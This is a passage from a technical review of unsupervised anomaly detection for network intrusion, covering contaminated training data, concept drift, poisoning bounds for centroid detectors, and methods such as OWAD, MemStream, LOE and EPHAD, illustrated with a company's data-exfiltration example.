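Bashari and colleagues ask an expert to label the m highest-scoring reference points, then remove only the confirmed anomalies. They call this Label-Trim. Some of the highest-scoring points will be normal, and deleting those too would lower the threshold too far and cause extra false alarms.

They tested it on image data with a target false positive rate of 1%. The normal images came from one collection of photographs and the anomalies from six others. The reference sample had 3,000 images, the expert labelled 50, and the detector's training data had the same contamination rate as the reference sample. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate relative to no cleaning, followed by the false positive rate.

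| Cleaning | ε = 1% | ε = 3% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.8% | 1.00, 0.5% | 1.00, 0.4% |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.17, 1.0% | 1.52, 1.0% | 1.79, 0.8% |
| All anomalies removed | 1.17, 1.0% | 1.55, 1.0% | 1.96, 0.9% |
| Highest scores deleted without labels | 1.66, 1.7% | 2.79, 2.7% | 4.16, 3.6% |

Deleting the highest-scoring points without using labels caught the most anomalies, but only by exceeding the permitted false positive rate. It exceeded that limit even though the number of points deleted equalled the true number of anomalies.

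At ε = 5%, the reference sample contained 150 anomalies, so 50 labels could remove at most a third of them. At α = 1%, Label-Trim still achieved about four fifths of the improvement from removing them all, because the threshold depends on roughly the 30 highest scores and the expert had checked all of those. At α = 2%, the threshold depends on about the 60 highest scores, and 50 labels achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement.

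These gains started from a low detection rate. When the anomalies were photographs of textures and ε was 5%, the detector caught 12% of them without cleaning, about 21% with Label-Trim, and about 22% with a fully clean reference sample. Since it missed about 78% even with the clean sample, most of the misses came from the detector's ranking rather than from contamination in the reference sample.

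The theory for Label-Trim requires m to be at most α(n + 1), which is 30 in this experiment. The 50 labels exceeded that limit, but the average false positive rate stayed within the target. If 50 randomly chosen points had been labelled and only the normal ones used as the reference sample, the lowest possible p-value would have been about 2%, so no point could have raised an alarm at α = 1%.

At the company, labelling the 50 highest-scoring flows in the reference sample and removing the confirmed attacks would raise the share of transfers caught from about half to about three quarters. Labelling 100 would raise it to about 99%, even though 100 transfers would remain in the sample. An analyst who recognised even one transfer would also have discovered the break-in, which matters far more than the threshold. But this works only if the transfers score high. If the detector has learned to treat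 them as normal, the analyst will label unusual but legitimate flows instead.

### Why many experiments miss this failure

AUROC and AUPRC can't show this failure, and neither can F1 if researchers choose the threshold on clean, labelled data, as Ozbek and colleagues did. In the example at the start of this section, that procedure would put the threshold between the ordinary flows and the transfers and give an F1 of 1, while the company's own threshold gives 0.67.

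*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) tests detectors with and without anomalies in the training data, and uses labels to search for the best threshold in up to 20 attempts. The study leaves realistic threshold selection out of scope and presents its F1 scores only as an example of what could be possible. To measure how unlabelled, contaminated training data affects the alarms, an experiment must also set the threshold from that data.

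## Why most detectors cannot be retrained on an unlabelled stream

Even a detector with clean training data and a well-placed threshold gets worse over time, because normal behaviour drifts. Companies install software, hire people and change suppliers, and traffic that was unusual in spring can be routine by autumn.

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) measured this decay on ten years of traffic to decoy machines at Kyoto University. They trained detectors on data from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on data from the same years, from 2011–2013 and from 2014–2015. Performance fell as the test data got further from the training years, and in the last period all the detectors did worse than chance. By then, the attacks resembled the normal traffic of the training years. About 90% of the traffic to these decoys was hostile, so detectors on an office network may decay differently.

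Detectors can also decay much faster. In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) monitored the logs of devices in a Chinese power grid. On one device, the detector raised 45 false alarms in the first week and 1,027 in the ninth.

The obvious remedy is to retrain on recent data, but nobody has labelled the recent data.

### The same batch can call for opposite updates

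Suppose the company starts again with a clean recording. Some weeks later, a batch of 10,000 flows arrives. About 9,000 look like familiar traffic, and the other 1,000 form a compact new cluster of nightly uploads to an outside server. The uploads may come from a backup service the IT department just installed, or from an intruder.

Let f be the density of the familiar traffic and g the density of the new cluster. The batch then has the density p = 0.9f + 0.1g, which fits the mixture model in two ways:

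- If the cluster is a backup service, the normal class has changed to p⁺ = 0.9f + 0.1g, and ε = 0.
- If the cluster is an attack, the normal class is still p⁺ = f, the anomalies have density p⁻ = g, and ε = 10%.

An update rule computes a new model from the old model and the new batch. Both inputs are the same in the two cases, so the new model is too. But the company needs a model that accepts the uploads in one case and flags them in the other, so any rule that uses only the old model and the batch must be wrong in one of them.

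Choosing at random doesn't help. If a rule accepts such clusters with probability a, it is wrong with probability a when the cluster is an attack and 1 − a when it is a service, and at least one of these error rates is 50% or more. A longer recording doesn't help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of p, which is the same for an attack and a service.

The argument weakens if the company adds information that was missing from the original batch. If the flow records also showed which program had opened each connection, the two batches might differ, and a rule could use the difference. The company might also know from past investigations that nine out of ten new clusters were harmless. Accepting every cluster would then be right 90% of the time, though it would still let in every attack of this kind.

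Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call this problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity". They consider it inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together, since recurring anomalies can look like the start of a new normal pattern. Han and colleagues conclude that someone has to label the drifting samples. Faber (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Anomaly Detection in Challenging Scenarios and its Application in Cybersecurity*, likewise notes that there is no clear separation between changing conditions and contaminated training data. The anomaly score can't resolve this ambiguity, because its meaning also changes. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) gives the example of large payments, which are typical in the holiday season and suspicious at other times, and treats this as a reason to adapt the model continuously.

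Methods that update without labels have to rely on an assumption about which new patterns are normal. Park and colleagues' detector, AnDri, keeps a list of normal patterns in a time series, activates or deactivates each one based on how often it has occurred recently, and adds a new pattern once it is frequent enough. This suits their example of a heart monitor, where a patient who starts running produces a new but healthy rhythm. But AnDri would also accept an intruder's uploads if they were frequent and regular.

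Other methods treat a rise in outliers as a sign of drift. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes an intrusion-detection method that compares the outlier ratios in recent and earlier data and updates its drift-detection model on the drifted data. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) updates an autoencoder without labels each time it detects drift. If an attack caused the rise, these updates would make the attack part of the reference for later comparisons.

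Waiting to see whether a new cluster persists is not a safe test either. Mandiant reports that intrusions go undetected for a median of 14 days, so a two-week waiting period would let about half of them into the training data.

### How common update rules fail

The simplest rule is to refit on everything. Streaming half-space trees do this after every window of data, as Moulton, Viktor and colleagues (2019) describe in *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams*. Each tree repeatedly halves the data space along randomly chosen features. A point in a leaf at depth k scores r · 2ᵏ, where r is the number of recent points in that leaf and a high score means normal. When the uploads first appear, their leaves are empty, so they score zero and the trees would detect the intruder. If 250 uploads then share a leaf, and a leaf at the same depth holds 20 familiar flows, from the next window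 onwards the uploads score 12.5 times as high as the familiar flows and the trees would no longer detect the intruder.

A more cautious rule is to refit only on points that the current model accepts, which is a form of self-training. Moulton and colleagues adapted a nearest-neighbour classifier to do this. It stores a fixed number of points and replaces the oldest with new points that it has classified as normal. To classify a point, it divides the point's distance to its nearest stored point by that stored point's distance to its own nearest neighbour, and accepts the point if the ratio is low enough.

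If the uploads come from the new backup service, they are far from every stored point, so the classifier rejects them and never stores them. The company gets 1,000 false alarms a week for as long as it uses the service. If the uploads come from an intruder, the classifier is right to reject them, but if it accepts and stores one by mistake, it will accept and store the next one too. The ratio is nearly zero for the next upload because it is very close to the stored one, which is far from everything else.

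Self-training can also damage a detector when there is no drift or attack. Suppose normal data are Gaussian and a detector flags points more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so it flags 5% of them. Each week, it re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from the points it accepted that week. The accepted points have a smaller spread than the full data, so the limits tighten. The false positive rate rises to about 9% after one update and eventually settles at about 18%.

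Trimming discards the highest-scoring 5% of points at each update. Its losses have no such floor if they compound, which happens when each round starts from the points that survived the last one, or from new data that the last model has already filtered. After ten such rounds, only about 60% of the original normal behaviour remains (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The rarest legitimate behaviour, such as the quarterly backup, tends to be lost first.

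If the company trims a fresh, unfiltered batch each time, the losses don't compound, but 5% is too little to remove the attack. Even if all 500 discarded flows are uploads, another 500 remain in the training data. (Cleaning a fixed training set once is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

The table compares these rules, along with not updating at all.

| Update rule | If the uploads are a backup service | If the uploads are an attack |
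|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 1,000 false alarms a week | Catches the uploads |
| Refit on everything | Accepts the service, as it should | Learns the attack as normal |
| Refit on accepted points | 1,000 false alarms a week | Catches the uploads unless one enters the training data |
| Trim 5% of a fresh batch | May discard half of the service's flows | Leaves at least 500 uploads in the training data |

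### Detectors that tolerate a mixture

Some detectors can be refitted on a mixture and still flag the anomalies in it. This is hard when the anomalies form a compact cluster that makes up 10% of the batch. The table gives the conditions under which each detector from the earlier sections would still flag the 1,000 uploads.

| Detector | What it needs to flag the uploads after refitting |
|---|---|
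| MCD | Familiar traffic forms one elliptical cloud, the uploads lie far outside it, and h is at most 9,000 |
| Isolation Forest | A few random splits separate the uploads from the rest, and the threshold is low enough |
| kNN or LOF | k is at least 1,001 |
| One-class SVM | The kernel is wide enough to treat each group as a unit, and ν is above 0.2 |
| PCA | Familiar traffic hardly varies in the direction that separates the uploads from it |
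| Autoencoder | Training stops after the network learns the familiar traffic and before it learns the uploads |

Some of these conditions are hard to meet. With about 26 uploads in each tree, Isolation Forest would score them at only about 0.56 by the earlier estimate, so the threshold would have to be close to a typical point's score. The SVM needs ν above 0.2 because the uploads can carry up to ε/ν of the total weight, which is half the total at ν = 0.2 and equals the weight of all the familiar traffic.

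PCA would fail outright on the flows in the earlier example. At ε = 10%, it absorbs a cluster into its principal components if the cluster is more than about 3 units from the average. A closer cluster has a reconstruction error no larger than that of an average normal flow.

Meeting these conditions doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a detector that still flags the uploads after refitting will flag them whether they come from an intruder or the backup service. With h = 7,500, for example, MCD can leave the service out of its fit until the service exceeds a quarter of all traffic. Choosing a robust detector therefore means assuming that any new minority cluster is an attack. That assumption may be sensible on a network that rarely changes, but it would cause many false alarms on one that changes often.

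### MemStream and its guarded memory

Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *MemStream*, tried to find a middle course between accepting all new data and rejecting all drift. Their detector first trains an autoencoder on a small set of normal data and stores the codes of those points in a memory. It then processes each new point in three steps:

1. It encodes the point and finds the K nearest codes in the memory.
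2. It computes an anomaly score, a weighted average of the distances to those K codes. The i-th nearest has weight γⁱ⁻¹, so γ = 0 uses only the nearest code and γ = 1 counts all K equally.
3. If the score is below a limit β, the new code replaces the oldest one in the memory.

The limit β determines how much drift the memory can adapt to. On the KDDCUP99 network data, MemStream had an AUROC of 0.980 with β = 1 and 0.938 with β at 0.1 or lower, the same as when it never updated its memory.

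A loose limit can hurt detection badly if an anomaly gets into the memory. Bhatia and colleagues placed one attack record in the memory at the start of a run on NSL-KDD. With β = 1 and γ = 0, AUROC was 0.771, while a stricter limit gave 0.933. Averaging over three neighbours raised AUROC to 0.888 with the loose limit, because a lone attack record can make only one of the three distances small. Three near-copies should largely remove this protection through masking by count, but Bhatia and colleagues tested only one planted record.

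However, on KDDCUP99 without any planted anomaly, averaging with any tested γ above zero reduced AUROC from 0.980 to 0.939 or less, about the same as with no updates.

So β = 1 was the best of the tested values on one data set and harmful on the other. Bhatia and colleagues searched for a suitable β on each data set separately, but the company cannot tell which value is best on an unlabelled stream. The memory size also needs tuning. On KDDCUP99, AUROC peaked at 256 stored codes and fell to 0.811 at 1,024, because a large memory retains outdated behaviour. On NSL-KDD, AUROC was still rising at 16,384 codes.

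In a synthetic test, MemStream gave high scores when the data suddenly changed, then lower ones as it adapted. This is the right response when a new service causes the change. But if an intruder's uploads also scored below the limit β, they would fill part of the memory, and their scores would fall too.

### Detecting a change without knowing its cause

The company could update its detector only when a statistical test detects drift, rather than continuously. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) proposes a test that also shows where the change occurred. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to normal data and treats each Gaussian as a "regime", such as email or backups. The "unexplained mass" of a new window of data is the share of its points that lie too far from every regime.

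A common rule counts a point as too far if it is more than three standard deviations from a regime's centre. This rule fails when the data have many features, because a typical normal point in d dimensions lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. With 64 features, that distance is about eight standard deviations, so the rule counts nearly every point as unexplained. Asadi instead sets the limit so that about 1% of a regime's own points fall outside it, whatever the number of features.

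Asadi compared clean windows of up to 500 points with windows in which 10% of the points were anomalies. On five of seven data sets, the new statistic separated them with an AUROC of 1.00. When only 2% were anomalies, its mean AUROC was 0.86, while the best of eight tests that compare samples without modelling regimes reached 0.73. Ten unusual points hardly change the distribution of 500, but they stand out when a test checks each point against the known regimes.

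The statistic can miss a change in the proportions of known regimes. If backups grew from a fifth of the company's traffic to three fifths, every flow would still match a regime and the unexplained mass would stay low. Asadi simulated such changes by oversampling the most common regimes. On the three data sets where nearly all points stayed within known regimes, the statistic's AUROC was 0.47, 0.17 and 0.01, while maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test that compares whole distributions, scored at least 0.98. In the two lowest cases, the unexplained mass usually fell when the proportions changed. A test that also flagged unusually low values could have detected the change on those two data sets, although Asadi describes the statistic as blind to this kind of drift.

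The company cannot use either kind of test to decide whether to retrain, because the 1,000 uploads would raise the unexplained mass from about 1% to about 11% whether they came from the backup service or the intruder. In Asadi's main experiment, the "drift" consisted of added anomalies, so retraining on the drifted windows would have been a mistake.

### OWAD: asking an analyst about a few points

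Han and colleagues' method, OWAD, uses a drift test to decide when to ask a person for labels. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the detector's raw scores into ranks among known normal points, so that the scores spread evenly instead of bunching together.
2. It compares the distribution of these ranks in old and new data with a permutation test, which shuffles the two sets to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.
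3. If they differ, it looks for a small set of new points that accounts for the change. It tries to reproduce the new distribution with as many old points and as few new ones as possible. An analyst then labels the selected new points and removes any anomalies.
4. It retrains the model on the confirmed points and the old points that are still representative. A penalty discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for old behaviour that is still valid.

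In one comparison of network traffic from different years, the test missed a real shift when run on raw scores (p = 0.13) but detected it when run on the converted scores from the first step (p below 0.01).

On logs from a supercomputer, Han and colleagues used OWAD to update a detector once, with labels for at most 30% of the new data, and tested it on later periods. Two periods after the update, the original model would have raised 6,585 false alarms and missed 39 anomalies. The updated model raised 2,519 false alarms and missed 35 anomalies, and its F1 was 0.65 rather than 0.42. Ordinary retraining with the same number of labels gave an F1 of only 0.43, so the choice of which points to label mattered.

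They then tried OWAD in the power grid, on logs from three devices. The table gives the number of false alarms per week.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original model | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated, as OWAD found no drift |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

For one device, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, and an operator labelled them in half an hour. On device C, the cause was a system update that had changed the order in which services started. On device B, the cause was a large change in the number of users and in their use of FTP, a file-transfer service. An intruder copying out files could also change file-transfer patterns, so someone who knew the system had to explain the change on device B.

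This trial shows that OWAD can reduce false alarms, but not that it prevents the model from learning to treat attacks as normal. Han and colleagues had no record of the true anomalies in the grid, so they counted only false alarms, and a detector that accepted everything would have raised none. They also left the effects of wrong labels and deliberate manipulation to future work. If the operator had mistaken an attack for ordinary file transfers, the update would have trained the model to accept it.

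Some detectors keep a "replay buffer", a sample of older data that they reuse in training so that they don't forget earlier behaviour. If the buffer contains anomalies, each update trains the model on them again, so Faber's method uses feedback from an outside human expert to help remove them.

### How far an attacker can move a profile

A new cluster is visible when it arrives, but an attacker could influence a detector gradually, with data that it accepts at each stage. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such poisoning can shift a very simple detector. The detector represents normal behaviour as the average of the points in its memory and accepts any new point within a fixed radius of that average.

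They measure the damage as the displacement D, the distance the profile has moved, in units of the radius. Suppose first that the attacker controls all the new data. If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, then after i new points

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker needs at least 19n points to move the profile by three radii, because each new point counts for less as the memory grows. This also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate drift. A detector that keeps a fixed memory of n points, removing an average point whenever it adds a new one, avoids this slowdown but is easier to attack, because D can reach i/n and 3n points are enough.

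Real attackers rarely control all the traffic. If their share of the new data is ε, normal points keep pulling the profile back. In the worst case, each attacker's point moves it by 1/n of the radius, and each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ε = (1 − ε)D, so the expected displacement can never exceed

D = ε/(1 − ε)

The limit is about 0.05 for a share of 5% and 0.11 for 10%, however long the attacker continues. A longer memory slows the approach to this limit but doesn't change it. At ε = 5%, the profile can move about 61% of the way to the limit by the time n new points have arrived.

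Kloft and Laskov tested this limit on real web requests and 20 types of attack. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to control about 5% to 15% of the traffic to get one accepted. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum share of 15.2%, and in simulations the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

These limits may not hold for the company. They assume that normal behaviour stays the same, so that normal points pull the profile back to its original position, but the company is retraining because normal behaviour changes. The limits also apply only to detectors based on an average. Nearest-neighbour detectors remain vulnerable to masking by count.

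The formula also assumes that the detector learns from every normal point. In practice, a displaced profile rejects some of them, which weakens the pull back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the system stops updating and restores an earlier, safe profile. The expected displacement then stays below

D = (ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α))

With ε = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058, slightly more than the 0.053 without the complication. They also suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, so the system can estimate the false positive rate reliably before learning from the data.

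Legitimate drift also raises the false positive rate, so the safeguard may stop updates just when the detector needs them. Someone then has to find out what changed. Measuring the false positive rate also requires points known to be normal, and Kloft and Laskov used a separate set of 500 harmless requests. *CND-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2025) and its successor *ACORN-IDS* (2026) make such trusted data part of the detector, combining them with the unlabelled stream. The company would still have to keep its trusted set current by adding verified backup flows whenever it installs a new backup service.

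## Removing, down-weighting or relabelling suspected anomalies

The company's first recording is a fixed set of 10,000 flows, and nobody has verified any of them. Several methods are designed to repair such a training set, or the detector trained on it, without trusted data. Most of them fit a detector, treat the points with the highest anomaly scores as suspected anomalies, reduce the influence of those points and fit again. The first detector may flag the wrong points because it has already learned from any anomalies in the training set.

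### Deleting suspects

SRR, short for "self-supervise, refine, repeat", is a method by Yoon and colleagues. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, it works in a loop:

1. Train an ensemble of one-class detectors on the data.
2. Remove the points that the ensemble scores as anomalous.
3. Train on the remaining points, and repeat.

The user has to decide how much to remove, and Patra and Ben Taieb point out that this requires knowing ε.

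Qiu and colleagues tested SRR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. At ε = 10%, contamination lowered the AUROC of NeuTraL AD from 0.957 to 0.913. SRR raised it to 0.935, recovering half of the loss. With another detector, which learns to recognise rotations and shifts of an image, SRR recovered only about a tenth of the loss.

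Bopeto, named after the Lingala word for hygiene, doesn't ask the user for ε. Masakuna and colleagues designed it to use the first few iterations of an autoencoder's training, when the reconstructions are still changing quickly:

1. Train an autoencoder for ten iterations. After each one, record the cosine similarity between every point and its reconstruction.
2. For each point, compute the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one iteration to the next.
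3. Run Isolation Forest on these standard deviations and delete every point it flags.

If a point's similarity rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the changes are all equal, so their standard deviation is 0. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.55 and up to 0.8 again, the standard deviation is about 0.25. Anomalies tend to have unusual standard deviations because the network reconstructs them less stably. The method still implicitly assumes a value for ε, because the Isolation Forest threshold determines how many points are deleted.

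Across eight detectors and ten data sets, Bopeto raised F1 by 11.2% on average. LOF gained a lot, as expected, because contamination damages it easily. On one collection of network traffic, its F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.80. The F1 of a plain autoencoder did not change, to two decimal places, on five of the ten data sets. The gains on individual data sets are uncertain because two tables in the paper assign some of the same gains to different data sets.

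Bopeto performed poorly once ε exceeded about 23%, and it also deleted points from clean data. It kept at least 90% of the normal points, but at that rate it could still delete up to 980 of the company's 9,800 ordinary flows, enough to include all 30 from the quarterly backup. Most of the wrongly deleted points lay in sparse regions or at their edges, where rare behaviour tends to be. Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that rare cases can carry useful information, but they treat anomalies in the training data as harmful noise.

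The nightly transfers would be difficult for Bopeto because it relies on anomalies being sparse in its new measure, and the 200 near-copies would all get nearly the same standard deviation. Isolation Forest could still flag them if that value were far from those of ordinary flows.

The filter that Livernoche and colleagues added to their score-matching detector deletes nothing permanently. It keeps a second copy of the network, called the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the main network's weights. For each batch of training data, the procedure is:

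1. Compute the teacher's score norm for every point in the batch.
2. Leave out the points with large norms.
3. Train the main network on the rest.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards those of the main network.

If the teacher keeps 99% of its old weights at each step, it reflects roughly the last 100 steps. The averaging smooths out fluctuations, and the lag probably helps because a slightly older network has had less time to memorise anomalies. But if the main network learns the transfers anyway, the teacher soon learns them too. The filter also needs a cut-off, and a strict one would repeatedly exclude the backup flows. The filtered detector had the best AUPRC of 14 methods on contaminated data, although the much simpler MCD scored almost as high.

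### Training with and without each point

Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber (2023), in *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, choose suspects in a way that takes advantage of memorisation. Their method, USDR, measures how much a point's error falls when the point is in the training set:

1. Divide the data into overlapping subsets and train a separate model on each.
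2. Compute every point's error under every model, and standardise each model's errors using the mean and standard deviation in its own training subset.
3. For each point, take its average error under the models that didn't train on it, and subtract its average error under those that did.

An ordinary point has many similar points in every subset, so training on it barely changes its error. An unusual point has a large error unless the model trained on it. If its standardised error is 6 under models that didn't train on it and 1 under those that did, its score is the difference, 5.

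USDR ranks the points without ε, but someone still has to decide how many to delete. Ulmer and colleagues skipped that step and measured only how well the ranking separated normal points from anomalies. They used sound recordings of industrial machines, including pumps with 12% faulty recordings. With PCA and moderate background noise, the average precision (a close relative of AUPRC) was 0.71 after training on everything and 0.99 with USDR. Training PCA on only the normal recordings gave 0.84, so USDR did better than training on clean data, presumably because it also uses information about the anomalies. In the hardest case, valves with loud background noise, USDR raised PCA's average precision only from 0.12 to 0.14.

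On simulated aircraft engines, averaging the errors of the subset models worked about as well as comparing them, so training on subsets probably mattered more in that experiment than the with-and-without comparison.

The arrangement of the anomalies may also have helped. Each subset was a stretch of consecutive recordings, and the faults came in one or three unbroken blocks, so a model that had not trained on a faulty recording had often not trained on its neighbours either. Ulmer and colleagues left isolated anomalies for later work.

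The company's transfers are spread over seven nights. Suppose each subset covers a fifth of the week, or about 34 hours, the proportion used for the engines. Every subset then includes at least one night's transfers. A model trained without Monday's transfers has still been trained on almost identical ones from another night, so its error on Monday's is just as low, and the transfers score close to zero. But the quarterly backup runs only once, so many models are trained without anything like it, and it scores high. USDR would therefore mark the backup for deletion and keep the intruder's transfers.

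Shorter subsets would avoid this problem, since most six-hour stretches contain no transfers. But a model trained on six hours of night traffic would also have large errors on an ordinary morning.

### Giving suspects less weight

Deleting a normal point by mistake removes all its influence, which is one reason to reduce a suspect's weight instead. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, do this in rounds:

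1. Train a detector with every weight equal to 1.
2. Score the training points and compute a new weight for each.
3. Train again, multiplying each point's loss by its weight.
4. Repeat for 10 or 15 rounds, then keep the model from the round in which the fewest points moved between the upper and lower halves of the ranking.

The weight of a point with anomaly score s is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(4(s − m)/r))

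where m is the median score and r is the distance from m to the lowest or the highest score, whichever is closer.

This formula doesn't need ε because it always gives the median point a weight of 0.5, whether the data contain no anomalies or 30%. It can also suppress a lot of normal data. Suppose the scores have a minimum of 4, a median of 9 and a long upper tail, so r = 5. A flow with a score of 14 then gets a weight of 0.018, which is almost the same as deleting it, even if it is only moderately unusual office traffic.

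The method helped Deep SVDD most. On heart-monitoring data with 9.6% anomalies, it raised Deep SVDD's AUROC from 0.645 to 0.853. An autoencoder's AUROC on the same data fell from 0.707 to 0.687. The autoencoder had reached 0.733 in its best round, but the stopping rule didn't select that round. Kim and colleagues report that in such cases performance peaked early and then declined as the rounds continued.

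On average, their stopping rule achieved 58.7% of the improvement available from always picking the best round, compared with 46.1% for stopping after the fifth round and 50.1% for using the last round. The rule checks whether the ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can be wrong. If the detector consistently treats the transfers as normal, few points will cross the median from one round to the next.

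The robust autoencoder of Zhou and Paffenroth takes a related approach, inspired by robust PCA. It splits the data X into a part L that an autoencoder can reconstruct and a part S that should be mostly zero:

minimise ‖L − L̂‖ + λ‖S‖, subject to X = L + S

where L̂ is the reconstruction of L. Training alternates between fitting the autoencoder to L and moving whatever it can't reconstruct into S. One version of the penalty on S applies to whole data points, so that S singles out a few anomalous records. A small λ makes it cheap to move points into S, and a large one forces the autoencoder to reconstruct nearly everything. The method doesn't ask for ε, but choosing λ amounts to a similar guess.

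Putting 200 nearly identical transfers in S adds 200 times as much to the penalty as putting one glitch there, but the transfers are no harder for the model to learn. The split therefore suits scattered contamination better than repeated attacks. Qiu and colleagues add that identifying anomalies this way is impractical in most settings because it requires training a new model.

### Training on suspects as anomalies

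Deleting or down-weighting an anomaly also discards what a detector could learn from it. Latent outlier exposure (LOE), the method of Qiu and colleagues, instead trains on suspects as examples of anomalies. It uses one loss for normal points, Lₙ, and an opposite one for anomalies, Lₐ. For Deep SVDD, Lₙ is the usual squared distance from the centre, d², and Lₐ = 1/d² pushes points away from it. For each batch of training data, LOE works as follows:

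1. Compute Lₙ − Lₐ for every point.
2. Label the share ε of points with the highest values as anomalies and the rest as normal.
3. Update the network once, using Lₐ for the suspects and Lₙ for the others.

A point's label can change whenever the point comes up again during training. After training, the anomaly score is Lₙ alone, since future anomalies may differ from those in the training set.

LOE needs a value for ε, but a rough one may be enough. On CIFAR-10, a guess that was off by five percentage points lowered AUROC by at most 1.4 points. Labelling the same share of every batch also causes errors. With batches of 50 and ε = 2%, LOE labels one point per batch as an anomaly. About 36% of batches contain no anomaly, so LOE mislabels a normal point. About 26% contain more than one, so it treats at least one anomaly as normal. Larger batches reduce these errors.

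A "soft" version trains each suspect on the average of the two losses, (d² + 1/d²)/2. This average is lowest at d = 1, so the network moves suspects to a moderate distance from the centre instead of pushing them further and further away. The soft version should do less damage if the backup is mistakenly included among the suspects.

The table gives AUROC for NeuTraL AD on CIFAR-10, clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and surveillance video of a walkway. Both image tests used ε = 10%.

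| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Video, ε = 10% | Video, ε = 20% | Video, ε ≈ 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.957 | 0.947 | – | – | – |
| No repair | 0.913 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| SRR | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.749 | 0.693 |
| LOE, hard labels | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.823 | 0.596 | 0.568 |
| LOE, soft labels | 0.949 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.715 |

On the images, both versions of LOE recovered most of the performance lost to contamination. On the video, soft labels performed best at every contamination rate. Hard labels were always worse there than no repair, and at 20% contamination they lowered AUROC by more than 0.16. Qiu and colleagues warn that the hard version can be overconfident in its labels.

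Qiu and colleagues also tested 30 tabular data sets at ε = 10%. With NeuTraL AD, soft labels gave a higher F1 than no repair on 28 of them, while hard labels gave a lower F1 on four. The test was probably favourable, because they made the contaminating anomalies by adding noise to anomalies from the test set, with the same variance as the anomalies. This roughly doubles the variance, so distinct clusters of anomalies blur together. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method handles an attack that repeats almost exactly.

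Mou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, extend LOE to time series. Their network represents each window of data as a vector q, reconstructs that vector as q′, and compares the directions of both with a common centre c:

Lₙ = 2 − cos(q, c) − cos(q′, c) and Lₐ = 4 − Lₙ

Training uses only Lₙ for the first several epochs, so that the network learns roughly what normal behaviour looks like before it labels suspected anomalies. A further term stops the network from mapping every window to the same vector. The user must choose ε and the weight of the anomaly loss.

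On measurements from cloud services, where 3.2% of the training windows were anomalous, adding RoCA's anomaly loss raised F1 from 0.437 to 0.501. On a collection with clean training data, F1 was 0.556 with the anomaly loss and 0.563 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoCA was also sensitive to its settings. With some weights for the anomaly loss, the best and worst of ten runs on the cloud data differed by about ten percentage points, more than the average gain.

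### Correcting the scores afterwards

Sometimes retraining isn't possible, for example because the company bought its detector from a supplier. The adjustment by Patra and Ben Taieb, called EPHAD, leaves the detector unchanged and combines its output with a second source of evidence:

1. Compute the detector's normality score s(x), which is high for normal points.
2. Compute T(x), the evidence that x is normal, from another model or from knowledge of the domain.
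3. Use s(x) + T(x)/β as the new normality score.

The method needs neither the training data nor ε. The evidence changes the original ranking more when β is small and hardly at all when β is large.

In terms of densities, the adjustment multiplies the contaminated density p(x) by exp(T(x)/β) and rescales the result. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that this brings it closer to the normal density p⁺, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exactly when

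average of T/β over normal points > log(average of exp(T/β) over the contaminated distribution)

If the training data are clean and the model has learned p⁺ exactly, no evidence can improve the density, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms.

When contamination is low, the evidence must be very accurate for the condition to hold. Suppose ε = 2%, β = 0.5, and T is 1 for points that look normal and 0 for the rest. If T is 0 for every anomaly, the condition holds when T is also 0 for 1% of normal points, but fails when it is 0 for 2% of them. The ranking could still improve when the condition fails, because the condition concerns the density as a whole.

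In the image experiments, the evidence came from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, which compared each image with written descriptions of normal and defective objects. At ε = 10%, adding CLIP raised one detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.757 to 0.977. But CLIP alone scored 0.986, so the improvement came from relying on CLIP rather than from combining the two. On a collection of industrial parts, CLIP alone scored only 0.657, and adding it lowered another detector's AUROC from 0.891 to 0.694. In some cases, the combination beat both components. On a different set of industrial parts, one detector scored 0.757, CLIP scored 0.745, and the two together scored 0.785.

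A version that automatically sets β avoided some of the losses, but it often did no better than the default of 0.5. In the second-to-last example, its AUROC was still 0.728.

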